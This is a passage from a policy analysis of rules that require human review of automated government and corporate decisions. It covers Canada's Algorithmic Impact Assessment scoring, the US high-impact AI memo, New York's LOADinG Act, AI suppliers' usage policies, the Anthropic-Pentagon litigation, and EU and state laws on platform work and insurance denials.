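Issuing a parking permit looks mechanical only because the city already used its discretion when it chose the population register as the test of who lives in the zone. Suppose a woman leaves a violent husband and moves in with a friend, but stays off the register so that he can't find her. The software refuses her a permit without anyone considering her case, whereas a clerk might have accepted a letter from a shelter.

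Discretion can also pass to whoever enters the facts. Australia's disability agency planned to have assessors interview people and record their needs in a tool called I-CAN, which would then generate a support plan. According to press reports that Brennan and colleagues cite, staff could not change the plan and could only request a new assessment with different inputs. An assessor who thought a man needed more help might therefore record that he "often" falls instead of "sometimes", and her judgment would appear in the file as a fact.

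An agency may also fail to update its software when the law changes. In 2022 Australia gave officials discretion over whether to cancel certain jobseekers' payments, but the system kept cancelling them automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that these cancellations were unlawful. An agency that tests whether the law leaves officials a choice must therefore repeat the test after each amendment.

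Limits on the type of software have a similar weakness. A ban on learned models would not have stopped Robodebt, because people wrote its averaging rule and could read it. A ban on automating discretion might not have stopped it either, since a person's income in a given two weeks is a question of fact. The scheme would have failed another of the French Council's requirements, that an algorithm apply only the law in force, but someone would have had to check to find this out. By contrast, a learned model that only reads the address on a blurry utility bill could do little harm if a person looked at every mismatch.

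Fixed rules are still easier to explain and correct when something goes wrong. The hardship office could therefore list a few circumstances that always qualify for a set amount, such as a house fire confirmed by the fire service, and let software pay those claims the same day. An official would read all other claims, including the one from the man who visited his sister.

Limits based on discretion or type of software don't depend on how much an applicant could lose. Officials have as little discretion over a pension based only on age and years of contributions as they do over a parking permit, but a mistake in the pension could cause a retired woman to lose her home.

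## Government rules scaled to the stakes of the decision

Some governments set requirements according to how much harm a system could do. Canada's federal government grades each system from level I to level IV. The US federal government applies extra requirements to AI that it considers high-impact, and New York State has listed kinds of decisions that need human review. All three governments have to judge the stakes before a system has harmed anyone, and they mostly leave that judgment to the agency that wants to use the system.

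### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, amended on June 24, 2025, applies to systems that departments built or bought after April 1, 2020. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire whose score determines the system's impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

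The risk questions fall into six areas. The questions about impact cover how the system could affect people's rights, health and income, how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. The questions about the algorithm include whether it can explain its results and whether it keeps learning while in use.

Suppose a department wants a model that recommends whether people should keep a disability benefit, and its staff's answers produce these scores:

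| Risk area | Maximum points | Benefit model |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 94 |

The model scores 94 out of 169, or about 56 percent, which puts it in level III (51 to 75 percent). Level I covers scores up to 25 percent, level II covers 26 to 50 percent, and level IV covers 76 percent and above.

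The department can lower the score through its answers to the other 41 questions, which cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness and are worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80 percent of those points, it deducts 15 percent from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

With 60 mitigation points, the department has 78 percent of the maximum, and the model stays at level III. Two more points, perhaps for consulting another group, would bring it to just over 80 percent. The raw score would then fall from 94 to 79.9, which is 47 percent of 169, and the model would drop to level II. Software may make the final decision alone at level II, while a person must make it at level III, so the two points could remove the official from the cases of people on the benefit.

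The deduction is sensible because testing data and setting up a good appeal process make a system less dangerous, and the prospect of a lower level gives departments a reason to do that work. But a system with a raw score of 45 percent stays at level II with or without the deduction. The deduction matters most for systems with raw scores between about 51 and 59 percent, which it moves out of the range where a person must decide. A system stays at level IV after the deduction only if its raw score is above 88 percent.

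The weights also mean that serious effects on people can't by themselves put a system at level III. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36 percent. It would need at least 25 more points from the other areas, which mainly measure how complicated or sensitive the project and its data are. Most systems that could seriously harm someone will score points there too, since they usually handle personal information. Still, a simple system with uncomplicated data could do serious harm and remain at level II.

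The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. Staff who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to select the option with the lowest score. In the example, if they were unsure about questions that should have added 10 points, the model would score 84, just under 50 percent, which would put it at level II without any mitigation.

Departments must complete the assessment twice, once when they start designing the system and again before launch. The first time, they can reasonably be unsure of some answers because they may not have chosen the data yet. By the second time, not knowing whether a decision is reversible is itself a risk, and a cautiously designed questionnaire would give that answer the highest score.

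### What each level requires

In November 2024 officials published their proposed amendments next to the existing directive, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The main requirements in that draft increase by level as follows:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effects | Little or none, brief, easily reversed | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse, possibly ongoing | Very high, irreversible, perpetual |
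| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | Only a person | Only a person |
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | Use of the system | Use of the system | Recurring, with technical content | Recurring, with technical content |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

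A deputy head is the senior official who runs a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required people to make the final decisions at levels III and IV, but it required no approval for systems at the two lower levels.

Accounts of the amended directive agree on the main point. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by a company that sells digital services to governments, says direct human intervention is mandatory from level III upward and Treasury Board approval is necessary at level IV. Unlike the draft, it says deputy ministers personally approve systems at level II.

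At levels I and II, people check the system's general quality and can override it, but nobody has to review individual cases. A level II system could therefore refuse someone a benefit without anyone reading her file, although the draft would entitle her to an explanation. At the upper levels, the draft requires people to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. This is better than requiring only a human signature, but it still depends on whether reviewers catch mistakes.

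The draft also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrides the system, and to use these records to fix problems. If officials override only 1 recommendation in 5,000, the department should find out whether the model is very accurate or officials are approving its recommendations without reading them. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* confirms that the final amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

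Even at level IV, a department may use software for decisions with irreversible effects if it meets the conditions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) suggests banning some uses altogether, such as inferring people's ethnicity from their hair and eye color, or taking police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. It proposes putting the bans in a different directive.

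The directive handles the selection of cases for investigation better than most laws on automated decisions. It treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and it covers tools that use facial recognition to choose people for extra scrutiny. If Britain had the same rule, the model that picks Universal Credit claims for review would probably need an impact assessment, even though officials decide each claim. The directive also covers pilots if their results affect real applicants.

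Other gaps have little to do with the stakes. The Government of Canada says the directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. Software that calculates a pension from age and years of contributions might therefore never receive a level, even though a programming error could leave thousands of retired people short of money.

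### Who checks the score in Canada

The department fills in its own questionnaire, so an accurate level depends on someone else checking the answers, which outside experts do for systems at level II and above. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer should first compare the department's answers with the evidence and confirm the level. If the answers don't match the evidence, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. Reviewers should normally have at least five years of relevant experience. A level IV system needs two independent reports.

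This is a real safeguard, but it covers only systems that score high enough to need a reviewer, and checking the score is the reviewer's first task. If a department wrongly scores a system at 24 percent, the system falls in level I and no reviewer sees the mistake. The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay her. Under the guide, it should manage conflicts of interest and preferably choose someone from outside the department, but a reviewer who hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. The department can reject her recommendations, and an assistant deputy minister considers the final report before launch.

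The amended directive gave departments until June 24, 2026, to bring systems they already had by June 24, 2025, into compliance. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for helping organizations comply with Canadian AI rules, gives the same deadline. There is little public evidence about how many departments met it.

The older evidence is discouraging, as it suggests that departments published only some of their assessments. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be published on the government's open data portal "(and some are)". She wrote this before the deadline, while the government was still designing the public list of AI systems that it launched in November 2025. A missing assessment might mean that a department broke the rule or that it decided the directive didn't cover its system.

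The secretariat that oversees the directive apparently saw a problem too, since one goal of its 2024 review was to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve and submit a summary of how each system meets the directive before the system launches, and that the secretariat publish an annual overview. The current questionnaire's instructions refer to a second reporting duty with the same number as the proposed one, so the government probably adopted some version of it. Having to approve the summary gives a senior official a reason to ask questions, but the department is still reporting on its own compliance.

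Departments that want to comply can also get bad advice. *SCITUS* lists peer review as required from level III, but the government's guide requires it from level II. A department that followed *SCITUS* could launch a level II system without the peer review that might have found that the system belonged at level III.

The penalties are vague. The 2023 directive allowed any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considered appropriate. The 2024 draft removed that section because a broader policy already covered consequences. Button lists the lack of independent enforcement as one of the directive's limitations. Someone who loses a benefit can still challenge that decision in court, but Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making* explains that whether AI made a decision unfair or unreasonable depends on the circumstances. Winning would not necessarily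 change the level assigned to the system.

Oversight may also soon move to a new federal agency, Digital Transformation Canada. McLaughlin (2026), in *Implementing AI in Government*, reports that the agency will take over selected functions from the secretariat. It is unclear whether these include responsibility for the directive. An agency charged with putting more services online might understand the systems better, but it would also have more reason to want them launched.

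### High-impact AI in the US government

The US federal government's main threshold is whether AI is high-impact, meaning that its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This definition comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces it in an unofficial copy. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but also to take precautions with high-impact AI.

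AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't leave this category just by adding a reviewer, which is the easiest way to avoid laws on solely automated decisions. But the agency can still argue about how much the output matters. Suppose an immigration officer sees a risk score along with interview notes and travel records. The score is plainly a principal basis if she nearly always refuses people who score above 75, but if she says she weighs everything together, the agency could claim that the score is only background. The memo doesn't set a percentage, and "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one.

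OMB reduced the room for argument by listing uses that it presumes to be high-impact when they meet this test. The list includes deciding who gets or keeps federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors, predicting crime and screening job applicants. It also includes translation that directly informs a decision, which makes sense because an asylum seeker can lose her case over one mistranslated date. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary.

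The memo's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme if a US agency had run it. Canada's directive probably would have, because officials chose to average people's income and the law did not require it.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test it before launch, assess its impact, monitor it afterward, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people a timely human review and appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Unlike Canada's directive at levels III and IV, the memo doesn't require a person to make the final decision.

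The impact assessment is in some ways more practical than a questionnaire. The agency must compare the system's expected benefits with those of its existing process and describe the quality of the data. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must then review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If the supplier won't let the agency see the model, the agency must test it another way, such as by submitting sample cases and examining the answers.

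A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following it would make people less safe, weaken their rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency follows the practices where practicable. People should be able to opt out of a pilot if possible, but someone who needs a benefit may not feel free to refuse.

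The chief AI officer's job is also to promote AI in the agency. She may still judge waivers well, since she may know the systems better than anyone else. But staff who have spent two years on a project will want it to continue, and to refuse a waiver she would have to disappoint colleagues she is supposed to help.

The strongest provision required agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed those practices. The provision reverses the usual incentive to delay paperwork, because an agency that delays must stop using the system.

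### What agencies did about the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. Some had met the requirements, others were still working on them, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

Among the agencies for which FedScoop gives numbers, the Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do. It filled in the compliance fields of its public AI inventory for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopy results and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage of development, which exempted them from the requirements. This is the best evidence that the memo made a large agency review its systems one by one, although a completed field doesn't show that a test was any good.

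The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that it had not finished the monitoring procedures or the independent review. The State Department provided no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

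The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a system for managing records, so the requirements no longer applied to them. These decisions may well have been correct, although reclassification so close to a deadline looks suspicious. An office assistant that drafts emails is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the agencies may have been too cautious at first. But employees can use a general assistant for almost anything, including summarizing a complaint against a colleague, so the agency would need to know how staff use the tool before it could be confident in the new classification.

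Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so apparently didn't need a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers deserve attention because they could indicate how well agencies are actually managing risk. He also thought they could become more common. For now, an agency that wants to avoid the requirements can more easily classify a system as not high-impact than defend a waiver every year.

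The most important gap was among agencies that use AI in ways that can seriously affect people. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services didn't answer FedScoop or post updated inventories, and neither did Commerce or Transportation. They may have complied without saying so, and a partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. But the public couldn't tell whether Homeland Security had tested Mobile Fortify, an app its agents use to photograph people and search a database for a match, or whether it offered people a way to challenge a false match.

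Agencies can't easily claim they lacked warning. Anex-Ries pointed out that the Biden administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024, so agencies had been working on them for about two years. Two administrations with very different attitudes to regulation kept most of the same precautions, which suggests that the precautions are not especially controversial.

### New York's LOADinG Act

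New York State put its limits in a statute, which an agency can't waive as easily as an internal policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, in December 2024. In its original form, the Act required continuing, meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems to deliver public assistance or in any way that materially affected a person's rights, safety or welfare.

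The reviewers had to understand the system's limitations, be trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. Agencies also had to assess each system at least every two years and stop using it if the assessment found discriminatory results. Agencies did not have to calculate a score, so a system that cut someone's food aid by $10 a month needed human review just as much as one that ended it.

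That simplicity has a drawback, because a caseworker who spends 20 minutes on a $10 change has less time for a family about to lose all its benefits. But it also removes the easiest way to avoid the rule. An official can get a lower level by adjusting a few answers on a questionnaire, but would find it much harder to claim that food aid isn't public assistance.

Lawmakers amended the Act in February 2025 to put more emphasis on disclosure, including a state inventory of AI systems and public information about the automated tools that agencies use in employment decisions. They amended it again in December 2025. Descriptions written when the Act was signed are therefore out of date, and an agency needs to check the amended text to see which review duties still apply to it.

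The Act also bars agencies from using AI in a way that causes public employees to lose their positions, hours, pay, or rights under a collective agreement. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, has criticized the Act, while public employees' unions have defended it.

The objection to the job protections is mostly their cost. Suppose an office has 40 clerks who retype figures from pay stubs, and software can do the same work with fewer errors. If the state can't reduce the number of clerks, it has to pay for both them and the software, so a sensible manager may not buy the software. Applicants then wait longer, and taxpayers pay more to preserve largely unnecessary work. The clerks could help applicants with their forms instead, but only if their job descriptions and union contract allow it.

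One argument for job protections is that human review needs experienced staff. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers to pay for a system will have few people left who can tell when the system is wrong, and it can't quickly rehire them when appeals pile up. The protections also weaken one bad motive for automation, because managers who can't cut staff have to justify a system by its accuracy or speed.

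This is a good argument for keeping enough skilled caseworkers, but it doesn't justify protecting every position that AI might affect. An employee who only retypes pay stubs may never have decided a case. A narrower rule could require agencies to keep enough trained staff to review decisions and to run the program by hand if the system fails. It could leave other jobs to ordinary bargaining. Unions could reasonably reply that agencies would underestimate how many reviewers they need, since their own managers would make the estimate.

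### How systems escape the strict category

Canadian and US agencies have to classify each system to find out which requirements apply, and both governments let the agency do most of the classifying. A Canadian department could misclassify the disability benefit model as level II by leaving a few answers unknown. A US agency could misclassify it by deciding that the model's recommendation is only one of several things its officials consider. Neither mistake would require anyone to lie, and the staff might sincerely believe they had chosen the right category.

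Canada's method lets outsiders see how a system got its level, provided the department publishes the assessment. A disability group can then read the answers and object that losing a benefit is not "easily reversible". The US test depends on how officials actually use an output, which outsiders can't observe. But the US categories are harder to game in one respect, because benefit decisions are presumed to be high-impact unless an official makes the case that they aren't. Canada could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum of level III for any system that can end someone's income, whatever its total score.

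The two governments also differ in what happens after a violation. The US memo is clearer, since it requires an agency to stop using a system that doesn't comply. But the agency itself decides whether the system complies, and the memo sets no penalty for continuing to use one that doesn't. When five departments posted no update after the deadline, OMB could ask them for reports, but a person whose face an app had matched incorrectly had no obvious way to make the agency switch it off. Canada's directive leaves the consequence to the Treasury Board, which must also approve level IV systems and so might have to punish a department for misusing a system the board had approved.

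Stopping a system can do harm as well. If a benefits agency turns off its software on the day of a missed deadline, payments may be late for thousands of people who had no complaint about it. Because officials know this, a threat to shut down an important system is less believable than a threat to shut down a minor one. The US memo allows for a safe shutdown, but an agency can do this only if it has kept a manual process ready.

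The cheapest improvement would be for someone outside the agency to recheck a random sample of classifications, including systems at level I and those the agency has called low-impact. If an auditor rescored 50 Canadian level I systems and found that 2 belonged at a higher level, the government could reasonably let departments keep scoring their own systems, but if she found 15, it would have good reason to take that job away from them.

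## Limits that companies set, accept or have imposed on them

A property company with 12 vacant apartments and 300 applicants could use a language model to read the pay stubs and references, score each applicant and draft 288 rejections. In many places, no law requires a person to look at those rejections before they go out. But the company has probably promised that a person will, because it agreed to its AI supplier's usage policy when it opened the account.

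Other companies choose to keep certain decisions for their own staff, or say they do. At still others, a statute or a union contract requires a person to decide.

### What AI suppliers ask of their customers

Two large suppliers changed their rules in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. Microsoft revised the code of conduct for its business AI services in April 2025, and Salesforce (2025), which sells customer management software, updated its AI policy in August 2025.

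| Supplier | Main requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone acts on it | Legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, healthcare access, public benefits, legal status |
| OpenAI | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Twelve areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine, essential government services, migration and critical infrastructure |
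| Google | No automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights "without human supervision" | Employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance and social welfare, as examples |
| Microsoft | No decisions "without appropriate human oversight" | Anything that may affect a person's legal or financial position, life or job opportunities, or human rights, or cause physical or psychological harm |
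| Salesforce | "the final decision is made by a human being" | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

All five policies cover the rejected tenants, but they require different amounts of human work. If a leasing agent scrolls through the 288 drafts at the end of the day and presses "send all", the company could call that supervision under Google's policy, and perhaps appropriate oversight under Microsoft's. OpenAI requires human review but doesn't define it. Salesforce's wording is harder to get around because it requires the person to consider factors besides the software's recommendation, which the agent didn't do.

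Anthropic's policy is the most detailed. It requires a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it, and it requires the company to tell applicants that it used AI. The policy also counts ranking rental applications as a high-risk recommendation. A company that used Claude to rank 300 applicants and read only the top 20 files would probably violate the policy, even if a person chose the 12 tenants.

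An earlier version of Anthropic's usage policy applied its high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers see, and not to dealings between businesses, according to the company's *Usage policy update*. An employer that ranked candidates for its own managers could have argued that the requirements didn't apply because no consumer saw the ranking. The current policy applies to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation.

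Anthropic does not require human review before a customer acts on some decisions that wholly favor the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim in full or granting a public benefit. A person still has to review an insurer's decision to pay only $600 of a $900 claim. The exception does not cover housing or jobs, which makes sense because giving an apartment to one family means refusing it to others.

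Two of Anthropic's other exceptions to its review requirement leave larger gaps. One exempts internal summaries that stop short of the final recommendation, even though a bad summary can decide a case. The other exempts applying a fixed rule where the model uses no judgment about the individual, which could include a formula like Robodebt's income averaging.

Companies prohibit a few uses of their AI even when a human reviews the output. Salesforce bars its AI from automated decisions about payday loans even if a person makes the final decision. Anthropic bans using its models to "make or suggest" decisions in law enforcement, including whom to investigate, which restricts case selection more tightly than most laws do. OpenAI forbids evaluating people based on their "personal traits". Read literally, that could rule out scoring job applicants for conscientiousness, although the examples that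 follow, such as social scoring, suggest that OpenAI meant something narrower.

The newer rules also cover agents. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users not to let its agent make automated decisions in sensitive fields without human involvement. OpenAI's November policy covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions, so letting an agent file an eviction case by itself would break the policy even if a manager had already decided to evict. Microsoft requires customers who build autonomous systems to include controls that let people monitor and stop those systems, especially before irreversible actions.

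### How a supplier would find out

A customer that breaks these rules can lose access. Anthropic may first warn the customer or slow its service, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. Salesforce treats a violation as a material breach of contract. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. None of the five policies requires the supplier to publish how many customers it has penalized for leaving people out of decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it has penalized any.

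A supplier would find it hard to detect customers who skip human review. It may see a request to score 300 tenants, but the request looks the same whether the leasing agent later reads every file or none. The supplier could ask customers to keep records of their reviews and then check a sample, as a regulator might, but that would cost money, annoy customers and earn the supplier nothing.

These clauses probably do more to assign blame than to change how leasing offices make decisions. If a rejected applicant sues, the supplier can point out that its customer promised to have a qualified person review the decision. The applicant usually can't enforce that promise, but a compliance officer at the property company can use it to insist on a proper review.

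### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's best-known limits apply to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That fall, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

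Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken his argument about reliability but strengthen the one about surveillance.

The department also had a serious argument, because elected leaders, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how they use the armed forces. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Secretary Pete Hegseth told him on February 24, 2026, that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

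Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no defense contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the administration's views and denied it a fair process. Under her ruling, the department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these penalties. She cited, among other evidence, an email that a senior official sent Anthropic the day after the department finalized the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a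 new contract.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Washington statute covers the risk that "any person" might "otherwise manipulate" one, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The ruling depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

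The majority said it did not dispute the California court's reading of the statute that court had considered. But the two courts disagreed about retaliation, because the majority found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as limited to hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

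The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly what the department did with Claude. The Washington majority relied instead on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. A supplier that puts a limit only in its contract may never learn that a customer has broken it. But if it trains an effective limit into the model, the government can treat that as manipulation and exclude the product.

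That reasoning could extend well beyond weapons. The National Law Review suggests that it could cover a software company just because the company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A model trained not to reject benefit claims without a person's approval would seem at least as exposed if an agency wanted to remove that approval step.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

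OpenAI's principles for national security work set similar limits in milder terms. The company refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, or high-stakes decisions, including on the use of force, made "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". The word "appropriate" leaves room for negotiation. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour is exercising some judgment, but the two sides could disagree about whether it is enough.

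### What companies reserve for their own staff

Companies also promise to keep people involved in company decisions, though outsiders can seldom check. In June 2025 about 50 American health insurers pledged through their trade association that medical professionals would continue to review every request they denied for clinical reasons, which the association described as a standard already in place. Nobody outside the companies confirmed how long those professionals spent on each request.

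How managers treat the people who review an algorithm's recommendations can matter more than a company's promise that those people make the decisions. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' time in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. Both accounts could be accurate. If the algorithm predicts 17 days and a case manager gets a poor performance review for allowing 20, she still makes the decision, but she has a strong reason to approve only 17.

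In a labor dispute, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, according to documents that The Verge published in 2019. Amazon responded that supervisors could override the system, but how much this protected workers would depend on how often supervisors did so.

Technology companies publish more about their internal rules than most employers do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" internal standard for managing the risks of its AI. The report is useful for understanding how Microsoft develops products, but it is the company's own account and doesn't show whether a person reads the job applications Microsoft receives.

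Withdrawn products are better evidence of a limit, since customers would notice if a company kept selling them. HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing candidates' faces. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft said it would retire tools meant to infer people's emotions from their faces.

These companies gave up a method, though, without handing the decision back to people. HireVue continued to score what candidates said. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon might well have kept an accurate version. A company that drops a tool because it works badly hasn't promised to leave the decision to people once a better tool exists.

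Outsiders could check these promises fairly cheaply. An auditor could pick 100 dismissals at random and ask who read each worker's file, when they read it, what else they looked at, and how often the same person had overruled the software that year. Few companies would volunteer for such an audit, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to.

### Platform workers in the EU

Companies that match drivers or couriers with customers can end someone's livelihood by closing an account. Uber told a Dutch court that its employees had reviewed the evidence before it deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the employees' role in the decisions to be much more than symbolic.

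The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires in Article 10 that a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. It is harder than most such rules to satisfy with a token human sign-off, because platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so.

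That last protection deserves wider use, because a reviewer has little real authority to disagree with the software if she can lose her job for doing so. If she reinstates ten suspended couriers in a week, for example, a manager who worries about fraud may think she is careless.

The directive still lets software assign work and set pay, but platforms must oversee the system and evaluate its effects at least every two years. Suppose a courier's rating slips after two late deliveries and the app stops offering her Friday evenings, when she makes a third of her income, but her account isn't suspended. She could argue that this is a decision of "equivalent detriment" under the directive, but a court would have to agree that losing her best shifts is comparable to a suspension.

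Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, so a courier's protection now depends partly on where she works. EU directives bind governments, and a worker generally can't enforce one against a private company if her government is late. She would have to rely on the weaker rule in the GDPR, which Uber's drivers used. The European Commission can sue a late government, but that takes years.

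### Insurance denials

Several American states have reserved a narrower decision for humans. Since January 1, 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying health care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

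Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to cover ten more days of rehabilitation for a 78-year-old woman with a broken hip. Under SB 1120, the insurer's software may collect her records and approve the request. If it predicts that patients like her usually go home after six days, the insurer can't refuse the other four on that basis alone. A clinician has to consider that she lives alone on the third floor.

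Arizona's HB 2175, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed in May 2025, took effect in July 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the denial individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source. That wording covers a nurse's recommendation as well as an algorithm's, so an insurer can't avoid the law by claiming that its software isn't AI. Texas, Maryland and Nebraska also passed laws in 2025 that restrict automated denials.

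These laws require human review of denials, where it probably matters most. Insurers have good reason to catch wrong approvals, which cost them money, but a patient who is wrongly denied treatment may be too ill to fight for it. The laws can't easily ensure that doctors review each case carefully, though. A doctor who signs denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would break the California rule, but a regulator would need time logs to prove it.

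State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. More than 60 percent of Americans with coverage through their job are in such plans. Two women in Phoenix with the same broken hip and the same insurer on their cards could therefore have different rights, depending on whether the insurer or the employer bears the cost of their claims.

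### Employment bills and union contracts

American lawmakers have been less willing to reserve decisions about jobs.

| Bill | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 7 | Stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers | Passed, then vetoed in October 2025 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Impose duties on developers and users of high-risk AI, including in employment | Passed, then vetoed in March 2025 |
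| No Robot Bosses Act (US Senate, 2023) | Stop employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for employment decisions | Died when that Congress ended |
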